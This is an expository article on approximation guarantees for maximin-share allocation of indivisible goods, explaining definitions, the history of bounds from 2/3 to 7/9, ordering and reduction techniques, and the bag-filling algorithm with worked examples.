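# Approximation guarantees for maximin-share allocation of indivisible goods

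## What a maximin share is and what fraction of it can be guaranteed

The maximin share is a standard of fairness for allocating indivisible goods, such as houses, paintings or places on a course, among people who value them differently. A person's maximin share is the most value she could guarantee herself if she sorted all the goods into as many bundles as there are people and then received the bundle she valued least. It isn't always possible to give everyone that much, so economists and computer scientists have spent more than a decade studying what fraction of their maximin share everyone can always be guaranteed, and how to find a division that achieves it.

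The older standard is proportionality, which goes back to Hugo Steinhaus's work on cake-cutting in the 1940s. It requires that each of n people receive at least 1/n of the whole, by her own valuation. This is always possible with a cake, but not with one painting and two heirs, since one heir gets nothing. The same example shows that no positive fraction of the proportional amount can be guaranteed either, as Kurokawa, Procaccia and Wang point out in *Fair Enough* (2018).

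Budish (2011), in *The Combinatorial Assignment Problem*, introduced the maximin share as a replacement, building on earlier ideas of Hervé Moulin. The problem was assigning seats in university courses, where each student needs a whole schedule and may not pay another student for a seat. The idea comes from divide-and-choose. If one person divides the goods and everyone else picks first, a careful divider makes the worst bundle as good as she can, and she can hardly call that bundle unfair because she made it herself. The working-paper version, Budish (2008), gives an example with two agents, a big diamond, a small diamond, a pretty rock and an ugly rock. A divider would put one diamond in each bundle. A rule that lets one agent choose everything she wants first gives her both diamonds and leaves the other agent the rocks, which are worth less than that agent's maximin share.

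### Definitions and a worked example

Let there be n agents and a set M of m goods. A bundle is any set of goods, possibly empty. Agent i has a value $v_i(g) \ge 0$ for each good g, and her valuation is additive, meaning that her value for a bundle S is the sum of her values for the goods in it:

$$v_i(S)=\sum_{g\in S} v_i(g).$$

Additivity is a real restriction because it cannot express that a left shoe and a right shoe are worth more together than apart. Kurokawa and colleagues defend the assumption partly on the practical grounds that people find it hard to state values for combinations, and that some working fair-division tools ask only for values of single goods.

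An allocation $A=(A_1,\dots,A_n)$ divides all the goods into n bundles and gives $A_i$ to agent i. The maximin share (MMS) of agent i is

$$\mathrm{MMS}_i=\max_{(P_1,\dots,P_n)}\ \min_{1\le j\le n} v_i(P_j),$$

where the maximum runs over all ways to divide M into n bundles. The inner minimum picks out the worst bundle of a given division, by agent i's values; the outer maximum picks the division whose worst bundle is best. A division that attains this maximum is an MMS partition of agent i, and every bundle in it is worth at least $\mathrm{MMS}_i$ to her. Other agents' values appear nowhere in the formula. Only their number matters.

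Agent $i$'s proportional share is $\mathrm{PROP}_i = v_i(M)/n$, which is the average value of the bundles in any division into $n$. The least valuable bundle can't be worth more than the average, so $\mathrm{MMS}_i \le \mathrm{PROP}_i$. The two are equal exactly when she can divide the goods into $n$ bundles that she values equally.

Suppose three agents divide five goods, which agent 1 values at 1, 3, 5, 6 and 9. The goods are worth 24 to her in total, so her proportional share is 8. All three bundles could reach 8 only if each were worth exactly 8, but the bundle containing the good worth 9 exceeds that. Since her values are whole numbers, the worst bundle is worth at most 7. The division {1, 6}, {3, 5}, {9}, with each good written as its value, has bundles worth 7, 8 and 9, so her maximin share is 7.

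An α-MMS allocation gives every agent at least the fraction α of her own maximin share:

$$v_i(A_i)\ \ge\ \alpha\cdot \mathrm{MMS}_i\quad\text{for every agent } i.$$

An α-MMS allocation with α = 1 is an MMS allocation. For agent 1, α = 2/3 means a bundle worth at least 4.67, so the good worth 5 is enough. The threshold rises to 5.25 at α = 3/4 and about 5.44 at α = 7/9, so in both cases she needs the good worth 6 or a better bundle. Above α = 6/7 she needs at least her full 7, because no bundle has a value strictly between 6 and 7.

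The guaranteed fraction is always of the maximin share, not the proportional share, and the two can differ greatly. If two heirs divide one painting, each heir's proportional share is half the painting's value to them, but their maximin share is zero because any division leaves one bundle empty. Giving the painting to either heir is therefore an MMS allocation. One heir must get nothing, so no allocation can improve on this seemingly weak standard for both.

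The same questions arise for chores, to which agents assign costs instead of values. The goal is to give each agent a bundle that costs at most a small multiple of her share, and the smallest multiple known to be achievable is 13/11.

### When everyone can have the full share

If all agents have the same valuation, each can receive her full maximin share. The agents have an MMS partition in common, and every bundle in it is worth at least that share, so they can each take any one of the bundles. No higher threshold can be guaranteed in general, because when agents are identical, every allocation leaves at least one of them with no more than her maximin share, which is by definition the largest minimum bundle value that any partition achieves.

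Two agents can both receive their full maximin shares even when they value the goods differently. Agent 1 divides the goods into two bundles using one of her MMS partitions, agent 2 takes the bundle she prefers, and agent 1 keeps the other. Agent 1 gets her share because both bundles are worth at least $\mathrm{MMS}_1$ to her. Agent 2's values for the two bundles add up to $v_2(M)$, so the one she takes is worth at least $v_2(M)/2$ to her. This is her proportional share, which is at least as large as her maximin share. Kurokawa and colleagues credit the observation to Sylvain Bouveret and Michel Lemaître.

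With three agents, this argument fails for the second agent to choose. For example, agent 1 might divide the same five goods into {a,d}, {b,c} and {e}, while agents 2 and 3 both value a, b, c, d and e at 6, 1, 2, 6 and 3 respectively. Agents 2 and 3 each have a maximin share of 6, from the division {a}, {d}, {b,c,e}. Agent 2 takes {a,d}, which is worth 12 to her. Agent 3 must then choose between two bundles worth 3 each, which is half of her maximin share.

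In this instance, everyone can get her full share. Giving a to agent 2, d to agent 3 and the rest to agent 1 leaves agents 2 and 3 with exactly 6 each and agent 1 with 17. Agent 1's division was a bad starting point for the other two, and a better procedure has to take everyone's values into account. Even then it can't always succeed, because for three or more agents there are instances in which no allocation gives everyone her full share.

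### What a ratio claims

Ezra and Garbuz (2026), in *Improved Impossibility Bounds for Maximin Share Allocations*, write the quantity at stake as follows, for instances I in which all n agents have positive shares:

$$\alpha_n=\inf_{I}\ \max_{A}\ \min_{i}\ \frac{v_i(A_i)}{\mathrm{MMS}_i}.$$

The formula starts with the smallest fraction of her share that any agent receives in a given allocation. It maximizes this fraction over all allocations of an instance, and $\alpha_n$ is the worst case of that maximum over all instances with n agents and any number of goods. The infimum of $\alpha_n$ over all n is the best fraction that can be guaranteed to every agent in every instance.

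A lower bound such as $\alpha_n \ge 7/9$ must be proved for every instance with n agents, while a single instance can establish an upper bound. Ezra and Garbuz showed that $\alpha_4 \le 20/21$ by finding an instance with four agents and eleven goods in which no allocation gives every agent more than 20/21 of their maximin share.

Good results on actual instances establish very little about a guarantee. Bouveret and Lemaître ran extensive simulations with several distributions of values and found an MMS allocation in every trial. Amanatidis, Markakis and colleagues (2015), in *Approximation Algorithms for Computing Maximin Share Allocations*, proved that randomly generated instances have one with high probability. Neither result rules out the rare instances that have none. A guarantee of 7/9 is only a lower bound, and most instances will have a better allocation.

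Two of the researchers who wrote *Fair Enough* helped build the free website Spliddit, where users divided a fixed number of points among the goods. When the program could satisfy neither envy-freeness (nobody prefers another's bundle) nor proportionality, it looked for the largest fraction of the maximin share that it could give every user. The theorem of Kurokawa and colleagues ensured that this fraction would always exceed 2/3. Spliddit moved to a different method for goods in May 2016.

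A second distinction is between whether an allocation exists and whether it can be found efficiently. If one exists, a computer can in principle find it by trying all $n^m$ ways to divide $m$ goods among $n$ agents. Four agents and eleven goods give about 4.2 million allocations, and Ezra and Garbuz checked their instance by trying them all. Ten agents and fifty goods give $10^{50}$, which is too many to try. Computing even one agent's maximin share is NP-hard, so an efficient procedure can't in general start by computing the shares exactly.

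Most efficient algorithms for this problem are of two kinds. A polynomial-time approximation scheme reaches the stated ratio minus ε, for any fixed ε > 0, in time polynomial in the input size, though the time may grow steeply as ε shrinks. A strongly polynomial algorithm reaches the full ratio, and its number of arithmetic steps is bounded by a polynomial in n and m, however long the input numbers are. A paper can prove different ratios for existence and for computation. *An Improved Approximation Algorithm for Maximin Shares* (Garg and Taki, 2019) proves that a (3/4 + 1/(12n))-MMS allocation always exists, but its strongly polynomial algorithm finds only a 3/4-MMS allocation.

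### The guarantees so far

Ariel Procaccia and Junxing Wang published the first version of the 2/3 guarantee in 2014. The exact bound in the journal version, *Fair Enough*, is slightly above 2/3 and equals 3/4 for three or four agents. Ghodsi and colleagues raised the general guarantee to 3/4 in *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Goods*. Garg and Taki then improved on 3/4 by an amount that vanishes as the number of agents, n, grows. *Simplification and Improvement of MMS Approximation* (Akrami, Garg, Sharma and Taki, 2023) obtained a larger improvement for small n, but it also vanishes as n grows. *Breaking the 3/4 Barrier for Approximate Maximin Share* (Akrami and Garg, 2023) was the first to beat 3/4 by a constant that doesn't depend on n, though the constant is less than a thousandth. Heidari, Kaviani and colleagues made a larger improvement in the autumn of 2025 in *Improved Maximin Share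 Guarantee for Additive Valuations*. Huang and Zhou made another a month later in *A Strongly Polynomial-Time 7/9-Approximation Algorithm for Maximin Share Allocations*, and also verified their main results in the proof-checking language Lean.

The first table lists these guarantees. Its two decimal columns give the value of each formula, and its computation column gives the efficient result that Huang and Zhou list alongside that formula.

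| Year | Fraction that always exists | 10 agents | 1,000 agents | Efficient algorithm | Work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 2/3 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 2/3 − ε | Kurokawa and colleagues |
| 2018 | 3/4 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 3/4 − ε | *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Goods* |
| 2019 | 3/4 + 1/(12n) | 0.758 | 0.750 | 3/4, strongly polynomial | Garg and Taki |
| 2023 | 3/4 + min{1/36, 3/(16n − 4)} | 0.769 | 0.750 | none listed | *Simplification and Improvement of MMS Approximation* |
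| 2023 | 3/4 + 3/3836 | 0.751 | 0.751 | none listed | Akrami and Garg |
| 2025 | 10/13 | 0.769 | 0.769 | 10/13 − ε | Heidari and colleagues |
| 2025 | 7/9 | 0.778 | 0.778 | 7/9, strongly polynomial | Huang and Zhou |

Not every row improves on the earlier ones for every n. The formula with the minimum had already given 7/9 for up to seven agents in 2023, since 3/4 + 1/36 = 7/9. It gives 10/13 for ten agents and exceeds 3/4 + 3/3836 until n reaches 240. The existence results of 2025 therefore brought no improvement for five, six or seven agents. They improved the guarantee for larger groups, where it had been only slightly above 3/4.

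The second table compares the best lower and upper bounds as of December 2026. Feige and Grinberg collect most of these figures in *Approximate MMS allocations for large number of agents* (2026). For three agents, the 11/12 comes from Feige and Norkin's *Improved maximin fair allocation of indivisible items to three agents* (2022), and the 39/40 from Feige, Sapir and Tauber. Ghodsi and colleagues proved the 4/5 for four agents. The statement about growing n was proved independently by Feige and Grinberg and by Lin, Liu and colleagues, in *(1-ε)-MMS Allocations* (2026), both in November 2026.

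| Number of agents | Always possible | Not always possible to exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 1 | 1 |
| Three | 11/12 ≈ 0.917 | 39/40 = 0.975 |
| Four | 4/5 = 0.800 | 20/21 ≈ 0.952 |
| All n together | 7/9 ≈ 0.778 | 20/21 ≈ 0.952 |
| n growing | a ratio that tends to 1 | 1 − c/(log n)² for large n, with a constant c > 0 |

The bound 20/21 appears twice because a guarantee for all n must also cover four agents, so the four-agent instance limits it. That instance doesn't impose the same limit on larger groups. Because the best ratio tends to 1 as n grows, only finitely many values of n can have a ratio below 20/21, and the best constant for all n must be the best ratio for some specific n. Nobody knows which n that is, or where between 7/9 and 20/21 the constant lies.

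Older work often gives 3/4 or 7/8 as the state of the art, but both figures are out of date. The best general ratio was 3/4 from 2018 until small improvements began in 2019, and 3/4 remained the best constant independent of n until 2023. Amanatidis and colleagues proved the 7/8 guarantee in 2015 for three agents only, improving on 3/4 for that case. Laurent Gourvès and Jérôme Monnot later raised the three-agent ratio to 8/9, and a 2022 result raised it to 11/12.

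## Preparing the instance: scaling, a common order and valid reductions

Most procedures for finding a good α-MMS allocation simplify the instance first, without weakening the guarantee. They rescale each agent's values so that her maximin share is 1, then replace the goods by ranks so that all agents agree on which goods are better. They then give small bundles to agents who accept them, as long as nobody else's share falls. The first two steps still appear in the newest work, such as that of Lin and colleagues.

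### Scaling each agent's share to 1

Multiplying all of an agent's values by a positive number c multiplies the value of every bundle, and therefore her maximin share, by c. The ratio of a bundle's value to her share doesn't change. So if her share is positive, we can divide all her values by it, and an α-MMS allocation then has to give her a bundle worth at least α. If her share is zero, an empty bundle is enough, so a procedure can set her aside.

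Each agent can use her own scale because the definition of a maximin-share allocation doesn't compare one agent's values with another's. *Approximation Algorithms for Maximin Fair Division* (Barman and Krishnamurthy, 2017) contrasts this with the Santa Claus problem, which asks for the allocation that maximizes the smallest value any agent receives. In that problem, rescaling one agent's values can change which allocation is best.

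Many proofs need slightly more than scaling an agent's share to 1. Suppose one of three agents values five goods at 10, 7, 6, 5 and 4. These whole numbers total 32, so her worst bundle can be worth at most 10, and the partition {10}, {7, 5}, {6, 4} achieves this. Dividing her values by 10 makes the three bundles worth 1, 1.2 and 1. The extra 0.2 doesn't raise her share, but it makes her total value harder to reason about.

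Normalization removes the excess. If $P_1,\dots,P_n$ is an MMS partition of agent i, each good g in $P_j$ gets the new value

$$\hat v_i(g)=\frac{v_i(g)}{v_i(P_j)}.$$

In the example, 7 becomes 7/12 ≈ 0.583 and 5 becomes 5/12 ≈ 0.417, while the other three goods are worth 1, 0.6 and 0.4. Every bundle of the partition is now worth exactly 1. The new values are safe to use because they never overstate a bundle. Since $v_i(P_j)\ge \mathrm{MMS}_i$, no good's new value exceeds its old value divided by her share, and adding up the goods in her bundle gives

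$$v_i(A_i)\ \ge\ \hat v_i(A_i)\cdot \mathrm{MMS}_i .$$

A bundle worth α on the new scale is therefore worth at least the fraction α of her true share.

*Simplification and Improvement of MMS Approximation* added normalization to the algorithm of Garg and Taki, which made the proof much simpler. Each agent's values for the goods then total exactly n, and two goods that are together worth more than 1 to her can't lie in the same bundle of any of her MMS partitions. But normalization needs an MMS partition, which is NP-hard to find. Procedures that must run without one use targets in place of the shares, and choosing those targets takes separate work.

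### Replacing goods by ranks

In an ordered instance, all agents rank the goods in the same way, though they may disagree about how much better one good is than the next. Sorting turns any instance into an ordered one. Each agent lists her values from largest to smallest, and the value of rank r to her is the r-th number on her list:

$$v'_i(r)=\text{the } r\text{-th largest of the values } v_i(g),\ g\in M.$$

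A procedure can then allocate the ranks 1, …, m as if they were goods. Every agent's maximin share stays the same, because it depends only on the numbers in her list, not on which good has which number.

The allocation of ranks must then be converted into an allocation of the real goods. *Characterizing Conflicts in Fair Division of Indivisible Goods* (Bouveret and Lemaître, 2014) showed how to do this when the ranks give every agent her full maximin share. Barman and Krishnamurthy observed that the same proof works for any set of thresholds, so it also covers α-MMS allocations.

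Take any allocation $A'$ of the ranks and go through them in order, from 1 to m. At rank r, the agent who owns that rank picks the good she values most among those still available. Only r − 1 goods have gone by then, so at least one of her r most valuable goods is still there. Her pick is worth at least $v'_i(r)$ to her. Adding up her picks gives

$$v_i(A_i)\ \ge\ v'_i(A'_i)\quad\text{for every agent } i.$$

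Bouveret and Lemaître give an example with two agents and four goods, which works well as a test of the conversion:

| | a | b | c | d | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | Rank 4 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 7 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| Agent 2 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 11 |

Suppose a procedure gives ranks 1 and 4 to agent 1, worth 12 to her, and ranks 2 and 3 to agent 2, worth 14 to her. The picking order is then agent 1, agent 2, agent 2, agent 1. Agent 1 picks d. Agent 2 picks b and c, which she values equally, in that order. Agent 1 takes the remaining good, a. Agent 2 gets 14, the same value as her ranks. Agent 1 gets 17 instead of 12, because her last pick is a good that she ranks second and agent 2 ranks last.

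Giving each agent the goods in those positions on her own list, instead of having the agents pick, can fail. Agent 1's first and fourth goods are d and b. Agent 2 is indifferent between b, c and d, so her second and third goods could be c and d. Both agents would then claim d, and nobody would get a. The picks must also follow the order of the ranks, not the order in which the procedure handed out bundles, so an agent who received ranks 3 and 4 in the first step still picks after the owners of ranks 1 and 2.

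The conversion implies that ordered instances are the hardest, since any fraction achievable for the ranks is also achievable for the goods. The reverse doesn't hold. In the example, the two agents can get 17 and 14, but in the ordered version agent 1 can reach 17 only by taking ranks 1 and 2, which leaves agent 2 with 11. Agents are easier to satisfy when they want different things. In Bouveret and Lemaître's simulations with three agents and six goods, 991 of 1,000 random instances had a proportional allocation, but only 775 of their ordered versions did. For envy-free allocations, the numbers were 933 and 374.

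Sorting therefore does not weaken a worst-case guarantee, though it can cause a procedure to miss a better allocation of the particular goods. It also lets a procedure specify a bundle by position, such as "the third and fourth best goods", because each position now refers to the same good for every agent.

### Valid reductions

Suppose k agents remain, with a set U of goods that nobody has received yet. Write $\mathrm{MMS}_j^{k}(U)$ for agent j's maximin share when she divides U into k bundles. Giving a bundle S to agent i, who then leaves, is a valid reduction at level α if

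$$v_i(S)\ge\alpha\cdot\mathrm{MMS}_i^{k}(U)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{MMS}_j^{k-1}(U\setminus S)\ge \mathrm{MMS}_j^{k}(U)\ \text{ for every other agent } j.$$

Agent i is satisfied, and each remaining agent's maximin share in the smaller problem is at least as large as before. Any α-MMS allocation of the smaller problem, together with S for agent i, is therefore an α-MMS allocation of the larger one. A procedure can repeat such steps until it finds no more.

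Four bundles always work in an ordered instance, provided some agent accepts them, meaning that she values the bundle at α or more on the scale where her share is 1. Numbering the remaining goods from best to worst, they are

$$\{1\},\quad \{k,\,k+1\},\quad \{2k-1,\,2k,\,2k+1\},\quad \{3k-2,\,3k-1,\,3k,\,3k+1\}.$$

In each of the four reductions, the bundle consists of the last q + 1 of the best qk + 1 goods, where q is 0, 1, 2 or 3. One proof by the pigeonhole principle covers every case.

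Let j be any agent who stays, and let $P_1,\dots,P_k$ be an MMS partition of the remaining goods by her values. The best qk + 1 goods lie in only k bundles, so some bundle P contains at least q + 1 of them. S consists of the worst q + 1 of these goods, so if P is missing some goods of S, it contains at least as many of the better ones. Agent j exchanges each missing good for one of these better goods, which is worth at least as much to her. P now contains all of S, and the other bundles haven't lost value. She can then remove S and move any other goods in P to the other bundles, which leaves k − 1 bundles, each worth at least her old share.

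The exchange works as follows for the agent who values five goods at 10, 7, 6, 5 and 4. Three agents remain, and one of the others accepts the goods ranked third and fourth, which the first agent values at 6 and 5. In the first agent's partition {10}, {7, 5}, {6, 4}, the bundle {7, 5} contains two of the best four goods. It lacks the 6, so she swaps the 7 for the 6, and the partition becomes {10}, {6, 5}, {7, 4}. After {6, 5} is removed, she still has two bundles, worth 10 and 11.

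Heidari and colleagues also use the five-good bundle {4k − 3, …, 4k + 1}, which continues the pattern. In each bundle, they replace the last good with the worst one that still leaves the bundle acceptable to some agent. This is also valid, because the other agents are left with a better good in place of a worse one. Akrami and Garg omit the pair {k, k + 1} but use the bundle of four. If there are fewer goods than a rule requires, Huang and Zhou add dummy goods worth zero to everyone, which changes no agent's share.

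### Bounds when no reduction applies

Reductions are useful even after they stop, because every agent who rejects a bundle reveals an upper bound on her values. Suppose every remaining agent has a share of 1 and none accepts any of the four bundles. Each agent values the bundle of q + 1 goods ending at position qk + 1 at less than α. Its worst good is worth at most the average of the bundle, so

$$v_i(qk+1)\ <\ \frac{\alpha}{q+1}.$$

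Every later good is worth no more than that. The resulting limits at three common levels are as follows.

| Goods | Value less than | α = 2/3 | α = 3/4 | α = 7/9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | α | 0.667 | 0.750 | 0.778 |
| After rank k | α/2 | 0.333 | 0.375 | 0.389 |
| After rank 2k | α/3 | 0.222 | 0.250 | 0.259 |
| After rank 3k | α/4 | 0.167 | 0.188 | 0.194 |

These limits bound how far a bundle can overshoot in bag filling, a procedure that adds goods to a bundle until somebody accepts it. The rejected bundles imply slightly more than the table shows. For example, the two worst goods of {2k − 1, 2k, 2k + 1} are together worth less than 2α/3. Huang and Zhou use this bound at α = 7/9, where it equals 14/27.

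If agents reject the single best good, we also know that at least 2k goods remain. If there were fewer, an agent's MMS partition into k bundles would have a bundle with only one good. That good would be worth at least 1 to her, so she would have accepted the best good for any α up to 1.

The bounds hold only when all the rules fail at the same time. Giving away a bundle changes k and therefore the positions that the rules refer to, so a rule that failed before can apply afterwards. Suppose three agents divide 16 goods at α = 3/4. Agent 1 values the best two goods at 0.6 each, the next two at 0.3 each and the remaining twelve at 0.1 each, which gives her a share of 1. Agents 2 and 3 value the best nine goods at 1/3 each and the others at zero, so their shares are also 1. Nobody accepts the best good or the pair {3, 4}, which is worth 0.6 to agent 1 and 2/3 to the others. Agent 2 does accept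 {5, 6, 7}. With two agents left, the pair rule refers to the goods ranked second and third, which agent 1 values at 0.9 in total and accepts. A procedure must therefore test all the rules again after every reduction.

### How a careless reduction destroys a share

A reduction is not valid merely because some agent accepts a small bundle. Suppose two agents each value two goods at 0.7 apiece and twenty others at 0.03 apiece. Each agent's maximin share is 1, from one large good and ten small ones. At α = 3/4, neither agent accepts the best good alone, and the pair {2, 3}, a large good and a small one, is worth only 0.73. The longer bundles are worth far less, so none of the four standard reductions applies.

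Both agents could receive goods worth 1 to them, but a procedure might immediately give the two most valuable goods to agent 1, who accepts because they are worth 1.4 to her. The twenty goods left for agent 2 are worth 0.6 in total, so her maximin share falls from 1 to 0.6 and no later step can bring her to 0.75.

The pigeonhole argument fails here because the two large goods lie in different bundles of agent 2's partition, and neither bundle contains a better good to exchange for the missing one. Removing the pair damages two bundles, but only one agent leaves. Some later procedures give away the two best goods, or the best good with a much worse one, but only under extra conditions that limit the loss.

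There is no margin for error when the goal is the full share. *Maximin Share Allocations Beyond Weakly Lexicographic Valuations* (Teh, 2026) gives an example with two identical agents and nine goods worth 13, 13, 13, 13, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2. Each agent's share is 32. Either agent would accept the bundle {13, 13, 3, 2, 2}, which is worth 33, but that leaves only 31 for the other. Teh's algorithm chooses less valuable positions that still suffice. In this example it selects {13, 13, 2, 2, 2}, so both agents get exactly 32.

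### When shares rise, and the order of the steps

A valid reduction never lowers the share of an agent who stays, but it can raise it. For example, an agent who values five goods at 10, 7, 6, 5 and 4 has a share of 10 when they are split into three bundles, {10}, {7, 4} and {6, 5}. If another agent leaves with the good worth 10, the remaining goods split into two bundles worth 11 each, so the share rises to 11. If the agent's values were scaled to make the original share 1, the new share is 1.1.

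A procedure can keep the old share as its target even if the share has increased, because the guarantee concerns only the share in the original instance. If a later proof requires the share to be exactly 1, the procedure has to scale again. It may also have to normalize again. If an agent valued the removed bundle at less than 1, the remaining goods are worth more than k − 1 to her in total, so she can't divide them into k − 1 bundles worth exactly 1 each.

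Normalizing can in turn disturb the common order. In the partition {10}, {7, 5}, {6, 4}, the good worth 7 was scaled to 0.583 and the good worth 6 to 0.6, which reversed their order. *Simplification and Improvement of MMS Approximation* therefore orders the instance, applies the reductions, normalizes what is left and orders it again. The reductions don't have to be repeated, because normalization never raises a good's value relative to the agent's share. The value at each rank can therefore only fall or stay the same, so a bundle that everyone rejected before is still worth less than α to everyone.

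Undoing these steps in reverse order gives an allocation of the real goods. The remaining agents first pick goods according to the second ordering, which gives them bundles of ranks from the first. These bundles and those from the reductions together cover all the original ranks, and all n agents then pick the real goods in the order of the ranks they hold.

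## Filling bundles one at a time: the 2/3 guarantee

Once no reduction applies, bag filling can allocate the remaining goods. The idea comes from the moving-knife method for dividing a cake, which Dubins and Spanier published in 1961. A knife moves slowly across the cake until somebody calls out, and that person takes the piece. *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Goods* adapted this method to goods that can't be cut. With only the simplest reduction, bag filling guarantees everyone half of their maximin share. Adding one more reduction and choosing the first goods better raises the guarantee to two thirds.

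### The basic procedure and the guarantee of 1/2

We scale each agent's valuation so that her maximin share is 1, and fix a target α. We call an agent waiting until she receives a bundle. The procedure runs as follows.

1. Start with an empty bag.
2. Add goods one at a time until at least one waiting agent values the bag at α or more.
3. Give the bag to any one of the agents who accept it. She leaves with it.
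4. Start a new bag, and continue until nobody is waiting. Any goods left over can go to anyone.

Everyone who leaves has a bundle worth at least α, so the procedure can fail only if the goods run out while someone is still waiting.

For α = 1/2, first apply the reduction {1} until nobody accepts the best remaining good. Every good is then worth less than 1/2 to every agent who remains, and her share is still at least 1. Now fill bags. Let S be a completed bag, g the last good added to it, and j an agent who is still waiting afterwards. She didn't accept the bag before g went in, so

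$$v_j(S)=v_j(S\setminus\{g\})+v_j(g)<\tfrac12+\tfrac12=1.$$

When bag filling begins with k waiting agents, agent j can divide the goods into k bundles worth at least 1 each, so she values all the goods at k or more. Each completed bag given to another agent is worth less than 1 to j, so she always values the remaining goods at no less than the number of agents still waiting, herself included. That number is at least 1, so she would accept the current bag if it held all the remaining goods. This is true of every waiting agent, so the goods can't run out before everyone gets a bag worth at least half of her share.

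The same proof gives a stronger guarantee when the goods are small. Garg, McGlaughlin and Taki (2019), in *Approximating Maximin Share Allocations*, show that if no agent values any good at more than δ, for some δ below 1/2, bag filling with the target 1 − δ succeeds. This works because a bag is worth less than 1 − δ before the last good is added and less than 1 afterward. For example, if no agent values any good at more than 5% of her maximin share, every agent can receive at least 95% of hers.

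Large goods cause the difficulty, because adding one last can make a bag much more valuable than it needs to be. Suppose three agents each value three goods at 0.6 and twenty-four goods at 0.05, so each has a maximin share of 1. At α = 2/3, no agent accepts any good on its own. If the procedure adds small goods first, it can put thirteen of them in the first bag, worth 0.65 together, and then add a large one, which brings the bag to 1.25. The other eleven small goods and a second large one make a bag worth 1.15. The third agent is left with one good worth 0.6, which is less than 2/3.

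### Starting each bag with a large good

The remedy is to put the large goods in first, one to a bag. Starting from an ordered instance, the algorithm numbers the remaining goods from best to worst and applies the reductions {1} and {k, k + 1} at α = 2/3, where k is the number of agents left, until neither applies. Each remaining agent then values every good at less than 2/3 and every good after rank k at less than 1/3.

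The algorithm next sets up k bags, with good 1 in the first, good 2 in the second, and so on up to good k. The goods after good k form a common pool. The algorithm takes the bags in any order and adds goods from the pool to the current bag until some waiting agent values it at 2/3 or more. That agent receives the bag, and the algorithm moves on to the next one.

No agent accepts a bag that holds only its first good, so the last good in a completed bag always comes from the stock. For every agent j who is still waiting,

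$$v_j(S)<\tfrac23+\tfrac13=1.$$

It remains to show that the stock lasts. Suppose it runs out after the procedure has given away s bags, while agent j is waiting and nobody accepts the current bag. The s bags took at most s units of her value, so the remaining goods are worth at least k − s to her. All of these goods lie in the k − s bags that are left. She values the current bag at less than 2/3, because she has just rejected it, and each of the others holds a single good worth less than 2/3. The remaining goods are therefore worth less than

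$$\tfrac23\,(k-s)$$

to her, which contradicts the lower bound of k − s. So every agent receives a bundle worth at least 2/3 of her share.

Earlier proofs of the 2/3 guarantee were longer and relied on matching agents to bundles or following cycles of envy. The version above, with its two reductions and k starting goods, appears in Mehta's lecture *Fair Division w/ Indivisible Items* (2020), which credits the algorithm to Garg and colleagues.

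The original algorithm groups the goods by value instead of by rank. A good is high if some agent values it at 2/3 or more, low if every agent values it below 1/3, and medium otherwise. A maximum matching assigns high goods to agents who accept them. While there are more medium goods than agents, the algorithm gives the two worst medium goods to one agent. Some agent always accepts this pair, because at least one agent values the worse good at 1/3 or more and the better one at least as much. Once the medium goods no longer outnumber the agents, the algorithm starts each new bag with a medium good until none remain. Instead of computing shares, Garg and colleagues scale each agent's total value to the number of agents and rescale after every reduction.

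### A run with three agents and ten goods

In the following ordered instance, each agent's maximin share is 24, because each agent values the goods at 72 in total and can divide them into three bundles worth exactly 24 each. Agent 1, for example, can use {1, 6, 8}, {2, 5, 9} and {3, 4, 7, 10}.

| Good | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 15 | 14 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
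| Agent 2 | 12 | 12 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Agent 3 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 |

The target is 16, two thirds of 24. No agent accepts good 1 alone, and the pair {3, 4} is worth 15, 14 and 15 to the three agents, so neither reduction applies. The three bags start with one good each: 1, 2 and 3. In this run, the procedure first fills the bag that holds good 3, adding the best good in the stock each time.

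Adding good 4 gives {3, 4}, which all three agents have already rejected. Adding good 5 raises the bag's value to them to 21, 20 and 22, so they all accept it, and the procedure gives it to agent 1. Agents 2 and 3 value the remaining goods at 52 and 50, above the 48 that the proof requires for each when two agents are waiting. Both accept the bag with good 2 once good 6 is added, and agent 2 takes it. Agent 3 values the remaining goods at 33, above the required 24, and accepts the last bag once good 7 is added.

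| Bag | Agent 1's value | Agent 2's value | Agent 3's value | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {3, 4, 5} | 21 | 20 | 22 | Agent 1 |
| {2, 6} | 19 | 18 | 17 | Agent 2 |
| {1, 7} | 20 | 18 | 17 | Agent 3 |
| {8, 9, 10}, left over | 12 | 16 | 16 | Anyone |

If the leftover goods are handed out carefully, with good 8 going to agent 2 and goods 9 and 10 to agent 3, their bundles rise to 24 and 27, and only agent 1 stays below her full share. A different allocation gives everyone the full 24: {1, 7, 8} to agent 1, {2, 5, 6} to agent 2 and {3, 4, 9, 10} to agent 3. Bag filling does not find this allocation because it closes a bag as soon as someone accepts it.

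### The one-unit invariant

Both proofs rest on one condition. If k agents are waiting and U is the set of goods left, the bundle S that the procedure gives away should satisfy

$$v_j(S)\le 1\quad\text{for every agent } j \text{ who stays, so that}\quad v_j(U)\ge k\ \Rightarrow\ v_j(U\setminus S)\ge k-1.$$

In words, a bundle given away should cost each waiting agent at most one unit, where a unit is her own maximin share.

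This invariant is a weaker requirement than a valid reduction, which preserves an agent's ability to divide the remaining goods into bundles worth 1 each. The invariant preserves only the total value of those goods, and a large total can still leave an agent with a small maximin share. Two goods worth 1.9 and 0.1 total 2, but an agent who divides them into two bundles has a share of only 0.1. Bag filling can rely on totals because the reductions have already limited the value of each good. Those limits still hold as agents receive bags, since they apply to individual goods.

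The invariant also depends on additivity, because an agent with k bundles worth 1 each values all the goods at k or more only if the bundles' values add up. *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Goods* observes that bag filling guarantees no constant fraction for submodular valuations, under which a good adds less value to a larger bundle. With such valuations, all the goods together may be worth only 1 to an agent whose share is 1.

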